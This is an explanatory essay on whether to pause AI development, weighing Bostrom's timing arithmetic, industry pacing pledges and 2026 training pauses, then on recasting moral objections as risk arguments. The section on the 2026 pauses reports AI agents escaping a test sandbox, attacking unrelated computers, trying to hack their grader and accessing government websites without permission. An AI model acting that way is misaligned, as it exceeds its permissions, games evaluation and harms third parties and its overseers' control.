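Public support may depend on safety. Polling quoted in the comments on plex's (2025) forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* found that 64% of people opposed developing superhuman AI before it was proven safe, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. Some of the 64% might change their minds if scientists agreed that it was safe, and others might then ask for a vote.

### Three replies to a pause

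Opponents of a pause mostly give three replies, each of which combines a prediction with an assumption about values.

| Reply | What it predicts | What it assumes about values |
|---|---|---|
| Delay costs lives | Advanced AI will prevent a great many deaths | Failing to save people is as bad as endangering them |
| Rivals will not stop | Other companies or countries will build it first | Their building it would be worse than building it ourselves at greater risk |
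| A pause would not make AI safer | Researchers would learn little, or the pause would backfire | Safety is the only purpose of a pause |

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known recent case that delaying AI would lead to deaths. He answers the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by saying that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since disease and old age will kill everybody now alive unless someone finds a cure.

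Someone could accept Bostrom's predictions and still reject his comparison. Many people think a doctor may not endanger a healthy man without his consent, even to cure several patients. On that view, a company that kills people with a reckless launch wrongs them in a way that a government delaying a cure does not.

The reply about rivals is mostly a forecast, and events have tested part of it. In September 2026 Anthropic's head published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling on the industry to slow down. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had already dissented. This shows that rival companies will endorse slowing down when a competitor proposes it, but not whether they would keep to an agreement that cost them customers, or what China would do.

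Two months earlier, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They agreed that companies and countries face intense pressure not to slow down alone, but took this as a reason to ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing everyone down together. People who disagree about the danger can support this, because having the tools does not commit anyone to using them.

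In November Amodei still thought pausing was "both infeasible and undesirable". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, its benefits are great, and people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people couldn't build it safely. This makes safety a crux for him, although he doesn't say what evidence would change his mind. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) complains that Amodei mostly asserts that AI can turn out well rather than arguing for it.

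Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, also wants to keep China from getting ahead but favors a different policy. He argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume research but go as slowly as possible without losing the race.

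Amodei and Lifland therefore disagree mainly in their forecasts of how long it will take to make AI safe and how China would respond to a pause. Neither forecast would matter to someone who thinks it wrong to build superintelligence at all. "China will do it anyway" does not answer that objection, for the same reason that "our rivals will do it anyway" did not answer the company that refused to build a manipulative chatbot.

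Amodei has partly changed his mind about whether a pause would make AI safer. He says a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the extra time. He compares studying the dangers of AI in that year's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn from them, and he now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

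Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Research might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced suddenly when the pause ended. People might see an early pause as pointless and refuse a later one that was needed. These are claims about consequences, and Bostrom gives none of them a probability. He also says his analysis does not imply any particular policy.

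Even if researchers learned nothing during a pause, the public could use the time to decide whether it wants superintelligence. Amodei himself writes that society "must have a say" and that more time for public deliberation would be good. Someone who supports a pause for that reason can concede that it would not make AI safer.

### What a year's delay costs

The claim that delay costs lives is the easiest to put into numbers. Bostrom says that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent all those deaths if it went well, and kill all 8.2 billion people now alive if it went badly. The threshold rule then has lives on both sides. A year's delay breaks even when the number of lives it can be expected to save equals the number it costs:

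cut in risk × 8.2 billion = 62 million, so cut in risk ≈ 0.0076, or 0.76 percentage points.

If the chance of catastrophe is 10% today, a year's delay is worthwhile for people now alive if it lowers that chance by more than about 0.76 percentage points, to below about 9.24%. The world's population in 2026 is closer to 8.3 billion, but using that figure changes the break-even reduction only to 0.75 points.

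Several assumptions matter more than the population figure:

- *AI would prevent every death.* If it could prevent only half of them, the break-even cut would be 0.38 points. A slow rollout makes less difference than one might expect, because a year's delay would move the whole rollout back by a year.
- *AI goes well.* Nobody loses a cure through delay if AI would have killed them. If the risk is 20%, delay costs a fifth fewer lives in expectation, and the break-even cut is about 0.6 points.
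- *Every death counts the same.* People who die in a typical year are mostly old. If AI would give each of them ten more years, and a catastrophe would take forty from the average person, counting years instead of deaths lowers the figure to about 0.19 points.
- *Nothing else changes during the delay.* A year without advanced AI might also bring a war or a pandemic that it could have prevented, which would raise the figure.

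The choice between counting deaths and counting years is a value choice. The other three assumptions are predictions.

Counting people who have not been born yet makes a much larger difference. Ben and Chloe agreed about the probability of harm but not about how heavily to count it. Suppose they both expect that a year's delay would cut the risk from 5% to 4.9%, and that if humanity survives, another 100 billion people will be born, which would take less than 800 years at the current number of births per year.

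Ben counts only people now alive. Cutting the risk by 0.1 points would save 8.2 million of them in expectation, fewer than the 62 million lost to the delay, so he opposes it. Chloe also counts the 100 billion future people they both expect. By her count, the same cut saves about 108 million lives, so she supports the delay. Her break-even figure is 0.057 points, about a thirteenth of Ben's. If they both expected a trillion future people, hers would fall to about 0.006 points, and they would still agree on every forecast.

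Bostrom's reply to Yudkowsky and Soares will not persuade everyone. If nobody builds superintelligence, everyone now alive will probably die, but their children and grandchildren will live. If superintelligence kills everyone, there will be no more children. Someone who thinks only about the people now alive may see little difference between these outcomes.

Forecasts still matter to Chloe, but while Ben needs to know how much a delay would cut the risk, she mainly needs to know whether it would cut it at all, because she will support almost any delay that does. If a pause let a careless developer take the lead and raised the risk by 0.1 points, she would have a stronger reason than Ben to oppose it. Arguments about rivals and backfiring pauses therefore matter far more to her than the 62 million deaths.

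### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence reduced everyone's chance of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old today, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it with a probability x of killing everyone then increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 97%.

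The 97% limit depends heavily on the forecast of very long lives. If a successful launch raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the same formula would give a limit of about 33%. The calculation also compares launching now with never launching, which few people propose. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually.

He therefore asks how long to wait if the risk falls as research continues. In his models, the best delay is usually under ten years unless the risk starts very high and research is slow. Very fast research favours an early launch because the risk soon becomes small, and very slow research does too because waiting achieves little. He expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the finished system to study. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years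 before deploying it. Like Amodei, he thinks the most useful time to slow down is when researchers have dangerous systems to study.

The recommended date depends on value choices as well as on these forecasts.

| Value choice | Effect on the best launch date |
|---|---|
| Caring less about years in the distant future | later, but earlier if life after the launch would be much better |
| Being reluctant to gamble a normal lifespan on a very long one | later |
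| Giving priority to people who are worst off | usually earlier |
| Thinking that about seventy years of life is enough | later |

Bostrom argues against the view that seventy years of life is enough, because people who hold it may be confusing a long life with the illness and loneliness that often come with old age now. His argument may persuade them, but it is about what makes life good, and no forecast of AI's dangers could replace it.

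The models also overstate the harm of short delays. Bostrom assumes that everyone has a constant 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, which gives people another 40 years on average. That is 2.5% a year, but the real rate is only 0.76% (62 million deaths among 8.2 billion people), because most people are far from old. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% and a year's research would cut it to 19%. At the real death rate, the delay is worthwhile because it only has to cut the risk by more than 0.6 percentage points. At Bostrom's rate, it would have to cut the risk by about 2 points, so launching without the delay would be better under his simplest model.

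The largest value choice in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is to leave out future generations, as its subtitle, "Mundane Considerations for Existing People", indicates. Bostrom writes on the forum version that he had planned to include them but might never do so. He also cites his 2003 work, which shows that if future generations count, even very long delays can be worth it when they reduce the risk of extinction. The acceptable level of risk also seems to depend on whose interests count. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier analysis, suggests that humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more.

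Limiting the analysis to people now alive is defensible as long as readers notice the limit. Governments seldom give much weight to people who may live in a thousand years, and many give little to foreigners alive today. But a reader who takes "97%" as a scientific finding about AI has misread it, because the figure depends on a judgment about whose lives count.

In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. His objection is therefore partly about people now alive, the same people Bostrom set out to help, so it is possible to resist Bostrom's conclusion without counting future generations.

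### Who agrees to the operation?

Russell compared the AI race to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks the better comparison is a patient with severe heart disease who is considering dangerous surgery. The surgery might kill her at once, but without it she will die before long.

The comparison makes the risk look more reasonable, but it leaves out consent. A heart patient decides for herself whether to take the risk, while a company that launches superintelligence imposes one on everyone, including people who would have refused.

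Those people might have good reasons, because a delay does not harm everyone equally. To break even, a person needs the delay to cut the risk by roughly her own chance of dying during it. A healthy 20-year-old has about a 0.07% chance of dying this year, so a one-year delay that cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth it to her. A cancer patient with a 10% chance of dying this year would need a cut of about 10 percentage points, roughly 140 times as much as the 20-year-old needs, even though the two could agree about every forecast and each care only about staying alive. Bostrom similarly says that old, sick and poor people have reason to want an earlier launch than young people in comfortable circumstances do.

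This is a conflict of interests, like the wage dispute between Stevenson's union and company. Friedman's guess that people mainly disagree about predictions applied only to disinterested citizens, and everyone has a stake in when they will die. The conflict doesn't show in the average of 0.76 points, which treats the 20-year-old and the patient as one person with one chance of dying.

A vote could settle the question, and the statement's demand for public support suggests one. But a healthy majority could outvote the dying, and people not yet born could not vote. A signatory who wants a ban to protect future generations should not assume that public support will do so.

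### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 two companies paused some of their own work. OpenAI first did so in August. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company acted after an unreleased model escaped its *sandbox*, the closed environment used to test it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence that OpenAI's coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability in the company's own safety rules. According to Amodei, the agents in the Hugging Face incident attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them.

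The incident is a problem for Bostrom's plan to develop superintelligence quickly and pause before deploying it. In his models, catastrophe can occur only when the system is deployed, not while researchers study it. But the agents at OpenAI caused trouble during testing. The damage was small, but Amodei warns that a more capable group of agents with similar aims could take over much of the internet. If he is right, a pause after the system exists may come too late, and even someone who accepts all of Bostrom's values would have a reason to pause earlier.

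In September OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Its agents had gone beyond their instructions, including by accessing government websites without permission. The company said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press). OpenAI also held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

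OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), and now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. This specifically protects against the kind of trouble that led to the pause, so it counts against the claim that pauses never make AI safer. However, OpenAI might have been able to disconnect the models without pausing for so long.

The September pause met neither condition of the Statement on Superintelligence. OpenAI waited until it was confident itself rather than until there was a scientific consensus, and it did not ask for the public's permission to resume. This doesn't make the pause a mistake, but the statement's supporters cannot count it as a small version of what they want.

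On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was postponing *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the main purpose was to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

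The two companies stopped even though this gave their rivals a chance to catch up, which is some evidence that competitors will slow down without an agreement. But they stopped for only days or weeks, and Anthropic continued its other research, so this is weak evidence against the claim that rivals will not stop for five years.

### Two to three days

In the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. Lifland reports a median of two to three days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low. Postponing one training run has little effect in the model when the rest of the company's research continues.

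Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" relative to the gap between competitors, while Lifland's "two to three days" was an estimate of how much the date when AI becomes dangerous would change. Both can be right, because a company can give up much of its lead while hardly changing that date.

If the delay was meant to postpone danger, it achieved little by this estimate. Anthropic's other measure is a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland expects this wait, if kept up, to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The estimates are similar, but both come from the AI Futures Project's model, so one does not confirm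 the other.

Even the 60-day wait in Gould and Bostock's title is much shorter than the extra "year or two" that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk. Because he had named a length of time, his critics could check his proposals against it. Häggström had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the second essay, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have said 85 km/h instead of 50.

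The small estimate also weakens the argument that the delay causes deaths. If the delay postponed the benefits of AI by the same two or three days, it would cause at most 340,000 to 510,000 deaths. Counting only people now alive, cutting the risk of catastrophe by 0.004 to 0.006 percentage points, or roughly one chance in 20,000, would offset those deaths. Better security might easily reduce the risk by that much, though it might not reduce it at all.

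The estimate cannot show whether the six-week delay was worthwhile, because the forecasting model only produces a date and Amodei's stated purpose was to make the next AI model safer. If security added during those six weeks stops a foreign spy from stealing the weights, the delay will have been well worth it even if dangerous AI arrives no later than it otherwise would have. Even a three-month delay might not have been enough if the new security fails. Only people who can test Anthropic's defences and examine the model it trains in January could provide evidence about this.

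The estimate also doesn't resolve the disagreement with an engineer who thinks it wrong to train a model that the company cannot yet protect. She would want the delay even if it didn't postpone dangerous AI at all, because she objects to what the company would be doing.

The length of a pause matters to people who want one so that the public can decide. They need time for hearings, a debate and perhaps a vote, and two or three days is not enough for any of these.

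## Deciding whether to recast a moral objection

A woman who wants AI companies to pause so that the public can vote on superintelligence may meet legislators who ask only how dangerous the next model is. She can tell them she would want the vote even if the danger were small, and risk losing their attention. Or she can recast her objection as an argument about the danger. Scholars have studied the same choice in disputes over crime, guns and genetics, and they disagree about which course is better. The legal scholar who made the best-known case for recasting later also argued for the other side.

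### Kahan's defence of deterrence talk

Dan Kahan of Yale Law School made that case in a 1999 article, *The Secret Ambition of Deterrence*. Lawyers often defend a punishment by predicting that it will *deter* crime, meaning that fear of it will keep people from committing crimes. Kahan thought these predictions were mostly speculative and assumed the values in dispute. He still defended their use because he thought the arguments they replace are worse for society.

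A legislature debating longer sentences for people who attack gay men out of hatred can argue about values or about deterrence. If legislators argue about values, one side says the law must honour gay people as equals, and the other says it must not honour a way of life many voters condemn. The losing side learns that the state ranks its way of life below its opponents'. If they argue about deterrence, the losers learn only that a majority read the crime statistics differently.

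Kahan (2005), in *The Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein*, calls the language that deterrence talk replaces "highly assaultive". He had earlier suggested that the judges Oliver Wendell Holmes and Richard Posner were "secretly" trying to avoid such conflict when they argued from deterrence. By 2005 he thought cost-benefit analysis might do the same for risk regulation. In his view, a liberal state should not endorse one group's vision of the good society, and an agency that only counts deaths does not appear to endorse any.

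This defence does not require deterrence arguments to persuade anyone, as long as they leave the losers less bitter.

### What the death-penalty surveys show

Research on the death penalty supports Kahan's view that deterrence arguments change few minds. In *Public Opinion and Capital Punishment* (1983), the psychologists Phoebe Ellsworth and Lee Ross report a survey of 500 people in Northern California, of whom 58.8% favoured the death penalty and 30.8% opposed it. Most knew little about the relevant facts. They said their attitude would not change if they were wrong about deterrence. They also tended to endorse every reason on their own side, which suggested to Ellsworth and Ross that the attitude did not come from the reasons.

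People find it hard to predict how they would react to unwelcome news, as the research on GM food showed. Americans later did change their minds about deterrence, and that change is a better test than such predictions. Gross (1998), in *American Public Opinion on the Death Penalty*, reports that about 60% of Americans believed the death penalty had a deterrent effect until 1990, but only 51% did in 1991 and 45% in 1997. From 1982 to 1996, support for the death penalty stayed between 70% and 76% in the main national survey. In a 1991 poll, most supporters still thought that executions deterred crime, but only 13% gave this as a reason for their support, while 50% said "a life for a life".

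These figures are good evidence that deterrence was not a crux for most supporters, but much weaker evidence that talking about deterrence calms people down. In a 1981 poll 35% had cited it as a reason, so supporters seem to have been using the argument less by 1991. If Kahan is right, the dispute should then have become more heated. Instead, Gross judged in 1998 that the death penalty was less controversial than in earlier decades, because the two sides were so unequal in size. Kahan could reply that the heat of the dispute depends on how judges and legislators justify the law, not on what people tell pollsters, but the polls can't confirm that either.

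The Death Penalty Information Center's *Public Opinion* reports that support for the death penalty has fallen since the mid-1990s, and describes growing concern about fairness and the conviction of innocent people. This suggests that facts could change some supporters' minds, though the fact that mattered to them may have been how often courts convict the wrong person rather than how many murders executions prevent. A mediator who finds that changing one forecast would not change someone's position should ask about other facts before concluding that the objection is purely a matter of principle.

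Openly moral arguments did no better in one experiment that Gross describes. In 1994 researchers in Berkeley read one group a sentence defending the death penalty as "an eye for an eye", a second group a sentence saying that it discriminates against poor people and minorities, a third group both, and a fourth neither. Support was between 78% and 82% in all four groups. One sentence is a weak test, but the result is a reason to doubt that people will change their minds as soon as someone states the values at stake.

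### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on why

People can also avoid a fight over values without pretending that a forecast will settle it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls the result an *incompletely theorized agreement*, in a 1995 paper titled *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*. He explains that people in legal disputes often agree on an outcome and a fairly narrow reason for it without settling deeper principles. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular.

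The woman who finds automated asylum decisions degrading might negotiate with an economist who cares only about mistakes. They may never agree about dignity, but both could accept a rule that an official must interview every applicant the machine would reject, she because the applicant would meet a human being and he because the interview would be a second check. Unlike recasting, this doesn't require either of them to misstate their reasons. She can leave her principle out of the rule's text without claiming that her objection is about mistakes.

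Sunstein thinks such agreements make society more stable and let people with different beliefs show each other respect. His lectures, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, extend the idea from courts to democratic discussion. They open with John Stuart Mill's remark that people who differ in their "ultimate standard" often agree about secondary ends. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas apply the idea to AI in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They argue that people who worry about AI's present harms and those who worry about more distant ones can cooperate on urgent shared problems without giving up their separate goals.

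These agreements last only while both sides' reasons support the same rule. If a trial showed that the interviews introduced more mistakes than they caught, the economist would want to end them. The woman would then have to defend the interviews to officials who had never heard her real argument.

### The case for arguing about consequences

The cognitive scientist Steven Sloman thinks people should argue from consequences much more often. He calls a rule about how to act that permits no trade-offs a *sacred value*, which is similar to the protected values in the GM research. In *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous*, Sloman grants that good citizens need some of these rules, but argues that people also use them to skip the hardest part of a decision, working out how much of one good thing to give up for another. His example is the right to carry a concealed gun. If people ask what a law granting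 that right would do instead of whether it is right, they may discover that both sides want fewer murders, suicides and mass shootings.

Sloman cites an experiment by the political scientist Morgan Marietta, who gave students either absolutist arguments or arguments about consequences on subjects such as gay marriage and the death penalty. The absolutist arguments did not change the students' opinions, but students who read them were more likely to say that the issue was too important for ordinary democratic politics. An advocate who wants to negotiate with these students has a reason to avoid absolutist language, even when it reflects her view.

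Sloman also cites research by the anthropologist Scott Atran that complicates his advice. When researchers offered Palestinians and Jews money to cooperate with the other side, both groups became angrier and more willing to use violence. Symbolic gestures that recognised their sacred values, such as an apology, made them more willing to consider the other side's demands. Translating an opponent's principle into costs and benefits can therefore backfire. A company that answers the illustrator's complaint about permission with an offer of money might make her angrier, although findings from a war may not apply to a dispute over drawings.

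Sloman mainly asks people to reconsider how they frame their own positions, while Atran's findings suggest that they should be more careful when reframing other people's.

*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) gives the most direct advice for AI. It addresses the mistrust between researchers who study present harms, such as discrimination, and researchers who fear losing control of powerful AI. One of its five suggestions is to test contested claims empirically "where possible", since reliable evidence leaves less room for disagreement. For example, critics say that talk of extinction diverts attention and money from people AI already harms. Researchers can check this by tracking grants and news coverage, and some have tried.

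A critic who objects only to lost funding should be reassured if the money didn't move. But Bristow and colleagues also describe a difference in values that doesn't depend on how likely each group thinks catastrophe is. One group mainly wants to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while the other gives priority to those who already bear the heaviest burdens. A study of grants can't show which of these priorities is right. For conflicts over priorities, Bristow and colleagues suggest giving different teams within an institution responsibility for different concerns, which would let both kinds of work continue while the disagreement remains unresolved.

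### How research can prolong a dispute

Americans have already tried Sloman's approach in the gun control debate, with little success. Kahan and Braman (2003), in *More Statistics, Less Persuasion*, describe how both sides came to treat gun control as a question about whether guns make society safer. Social scientists responded with large statistical studies, including the book *More Guns, Less Crime* and the article *More Guns, More Crime*, but the political fight remained as intense as before.

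Kahan and Braman found in a survey that people's cultural outlook predicted their position on gun control better than their sex, race, region or political ideology did. People who favoured equality and solidarity tended to support control, and those who favoured hierarchy or individualism tended to oppose it. Kahan and Braman expected both groups to believe whichever studies suited their values, so they advised scholars to stop concentrating on crime figures and help citizens find a respectful way to discuss what guns mean to them.

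This is a problem for Kahan's 1999 argument, which used gun control as an example. If talking about consequences calms a conflict, decades of such talk should have calmed the one over guns. The conflict might have been even worse without the statistics, but nobody can test that. In 2005 Kahan wrote that the case for keeping values hidden depends on whether people can discuss risk in a way that is open about their cultures and fair to all of them. He was not ready to give up on that kind of discussion, but described himself as "very uncertain and ambivalent".

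In *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004), Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, explained why evidence can accumulate without ending a dispute. Several sciences usually study a complicated problem, each with its own questions and methods. An ecologist may study how a GM crop affects the plants around it, while a geneticist studies the crop itself. Both can do good work and leave the public with opposite impressions, so each side can find sound research that suits its values. More research gives both sides more to cite, and politicians can postpone a decision while they wait for it.

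Sarewitz wanted people to settle the value dispute openly, through politics, before scientists helped them reach the goals they had chosen. That order is not always possible. A parent who has no idea whether a vaccine works can hardly say what risks she would accept to have it. His explanation also applies best when each side can decide after seeing the results which facts count. If a company and its critics agree before a trial what result would change their minds, neither can easily switch to a more convenient study later. So Bristow and colleagues' advice to test claims is sound when both sides can name such a result, but otherwise Sarewitz's warning applies.

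### What a debate about consequences leaves out

Kahan, in *The Theory of Value Dilemma*, argues that people can't keep their values out of a debate about deterrence even if they try. He imagines a mother who kills the man who abused her child, and a racist who kills a Black man for dating a white woman. To decide how to punish each killer, a court needs more than a prediction of whether a long sentence would deter one kind of killing more effectively than the other. It also has to know how much society wants to prevent each kind, which depends on how bad people think each one is.

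Kahan adds that people are surer of their moral judgements than of complicated predictions about criminals, so the moral judgements will always decide the matter. He concludes that "we might as well just talk about what's more reprehensible than what".

The threshold rule for AI policy has the same gap, because a forecaster can estimate the probability of a harm but someone still has to judge how bad it would be. But Kahan's "always" is too strong, because his argument depends on the facts being uncertain, and some are less uncertain than others. An employer can measure how often a hiring program rejects qualified people, and a good measurement may well change the minds of people who disliked the program. Nobody can measure the chance of human extinction that way, so moral judgements probably have more influence on that debate.

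The sociologist John Evans worried about what happens to people who want to discuss ends. His *Playing God?* (2002) is a history of the American debate about human genetic engineering. In the 1960s, theologians and scientists argued about the purpose of genetic engineering, including whether humans should take control of their own evolution. By the 1990s, professional bioethicists dominated the debate. They mostly asked whether a technique served four ends they took as given: respecting people's autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and being fair.

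Evans attributes much of this change to government advisory commissions. Their unelected members had to justify their advice to citizens of every religion and none, and a short list of widely accepted ends helped them do so. Theologians who asked whether those were the right ends no longer had much influence, though nobody had refuted them.

Autonomy and fairness are values rather than forecasts, so this was not quite recasting. But as with the nurse whose hospital's form had space only for risks, the rules of the discussion excluded an objection before anyone considered it. The commissions also had a good reason for what they did. A Catholic and an atheist who disagree about what human life is for can still agree that doctors must not experiment on patients without their consent, which is the kind of agreement Sunstein recommends.

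### How audiences respond

An advocate might recast an objection simply because she thinks a practical argument will persuade more people. The psychologist Rabia Kodapanakkal and colleagues tested this in three experiments on crime-surveillance technology and hiring algorithms, published in 2022. Each experiment had more than 1,000 American adults. Some participants read a moral argument against the technology, some read a practical one, and a control group read neither.

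Both kinds of argument turned people against the technology, so an advocate doesn't need to recast her objection just to be persuasive. But the moral argument also made people see their attitudes more as a matter of right and wrong, and made them less willing to compromise. Kodapanakkal and colleagues' exploratory analysis suggested that the moral argument moralized attitudes by provoking anger and disgust, and that the practical argument made them less moralized by leading people to think the technology was expensive.

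These results favour practical arguments for someone who expects to bargain, but less so for a movement that needs people to keep objecting for years. A practical argument may win supporters while weakening the conviction that would keep them in the movement if the argument's forecast failed. Campaigners against autonomous weapons could face this problem if the weapons become accurate. But the participants read short messages from strangers, and a long campaign by people they trust might affect them differently.

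### Questions for an advocate or mediator

A school with 1,000 pupils, for example, plans to use an AI system that reads their private messages for signs of self-harm. Some parents think the school has no right to read the messages, but the school board has invited comments only on safety and effectiveness. In a trial, the system flagged 60 pupils, 50 of whom were in no danger. The parents could base their whole case on those 50 false alarms.

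*Would the objection remain if the forecast proved wrong?* Next year's version might flag 12 pupils and be wrong about only two. If the parents would accept that version, their objection is to false alarms, and they should argue about those as precisely as possible. If they would still object, a year of arguing only about false alarms will have taught the board that accuracy is what matters, and the parents will then have to say that it isn't. They should at least state both objections from the start and say that each is enough by itself.

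Recasting is less risky, though no more honest, when nobody will be able to check the forecast for decades, or when the board will decide once and never return to the subject. In those cases the argument only has to remain convincing until the vote.

*Does the argument mislead the listener about the speaker's reasons?* A speaker can leave out a reason without implying that it doesn't exist. But if the board asks the parents what would satisfy them and they answer "fewer false alarms", the board may spend $100,000 on a better system, find that the parents still object just as much, and have good reason to feel cheated. A useful test is whether the listener would act differently if they knew the speaker's other reasons.

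Some speakers have a good excuse for not stating their real objection. A gay pupil who has not come out to her parents may be afraid of what the system will reveal about her, and she can talk about false alarms instead without owing the board an explanation. A mediator can also get much of the calm that Kahan wanted without hiding anything, by announcing that this meeting will deal only with the system's effects, that some people also object on principle, and that the board will hear them next week.

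She should ask people about their reasons rather than accuse them of hiding some. Kahan joked that he would ask Sunstein whether avoiding cultural conflict was his secret ambition, and that an emphatic denial would prove it was. A parent accused this way can't clear himself, because his denial would be taken as proof.

*Who loses standing when only predictions count?* The company that sells the system has the trial results, while the pupils can only say what it is like to know that the school reads their messages. A board that considers only predictions will listen mostly to the company. Kahan made a similar complaint about proposals to give expert agencies more power over risk. He argued that experts may know how large a danger is but have no special ability to say what kind of society the law should express. Excluding objections of principle does less damage if people can raise them elsewhere,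 such as in court or at the next board election. If this is the only hearing, the mediator should ask the board to hear those objections too.

But a debate about values can also silence people. If most parents disapprove of pupils who ask a chatbot about their sexuality, those pupils are safer when the board requires evidence of harm before forbidding anything. Kahan's warning that public feelings about risk are sometimes unjust applies here. Recasting is easier to defend when it protects people from a hostile majority than when it protects a company from its critics.

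Changing the options sometimes achieves more than arguing about forecasts or principles, because people can agree on a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it. In surveys that Gross describes, support for the death penalty dropped sharply when pollsters offered life imprisonment without parole as an alternative, and dropped again when the prisoner would also have to work to pay the victim's family. Gross warns that the questions were forceful and repetitive, which may have exaggerated the effect. Still, someone who wants murderers to suffer and someone who only wants them off the streets might both accept that sentence.

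The school could read messages only in families where both the parents and the pupil agree. Many of the parents who object on principle could accept that, since their complaint is that the school would be reading private messages without permission. The board would still find some of the pupils in danger, though it might miss those who most want to hide that they are. Before agreeing to this arrangement, both sides should write down what would reopen the question, such as a suicide in a family that had refused or a plan to make the system compulsory.

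A few parents may think it wrong for a school to read any child's messages, even with permission. Neither changes to the system nor better figures will satisfy them. The board will have to vote, and if it votes against them, it should say that it has rejected their principle instead of telling them how accurate the system is.

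## Running a public deliberation that keeps values and forecasts apart

A government that wants to know what the public thinks about AI may convene a *citizens' panel*, a group, usually selected at random, that hears evidence, discusses it and gives advice. The organisers write the questions, so they can turn an objection of principle into a question about what will happen before anyone on the panel has spoken.

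### Agreeing on what counts

A panel can be useful without agreeing on a policy. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, argue that people who still disagree can reach a *meta-consensus*, which is agreement on which values, beliefs or options are legitimate, but not necessarily on how to rank them. They distinguish three kinds of meta-consensus. The example in the table is a panel on whether a care home should use robots to look after residents at night.

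| Kind of meta-consensus | What people accept | What the care-home panel might agree |
|---|---|---|
| Normative | The disputed values are legitimate | "Safety and human company both matter, though we differ on which matters more." |
| Epistemic | The disputed beliefs are credible and relevant | "A sensible person could expect the robots to prevent falls, or expect residents to stop calling for help." |
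| Preference | Which options are acceptable, and what the choice between them is about | "We are choosing how much the robots should do. Leaving residents alone is not an option." |

Voting also works better when people agree on what a choice is about. If three people rank a ban, robots with a nurse on call, and robots alone, a majority could prefer the ban to robots with a nurse, robots with a nurse to robots alone, and robots alone to the ban. No option wins, because each loses to another. This cannot happen if everyone places the options on the same line, from least robot use to most, and likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Someone who likes both extremes better than the middle is probably thinking about something else, perhaps that the nurse will get the blame for the robot's mistakes, and a moderator should ask what it is.

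Dryzek and Niemeyer describe a dialogue on AIDS policy in Colorado between gay activists and fundamentalist Christians who campaigned against gay rights. One activist refused to continue until the group treated AIDS as a public health issue rather than a moral one. The Christians thought it was entirely a moral issue, so the activist was in effect asking them to recast their objection, and they would not. The two sides made progress only after each realised that the other's values would not change. They agreed in writing that prevention had to suit people with a range of moral views, and they accepted both moral education in schools and sexually explicit material for gay men, although each side still disliked one of these.

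Colorado could adopt both measures at once, and a care home could offer residents a choice between a robot and a nurse. But nobody can build superintelligence only for the people who want it. Recognising each other's values will do less to settle a dispute when one side's policy rules out the other's.

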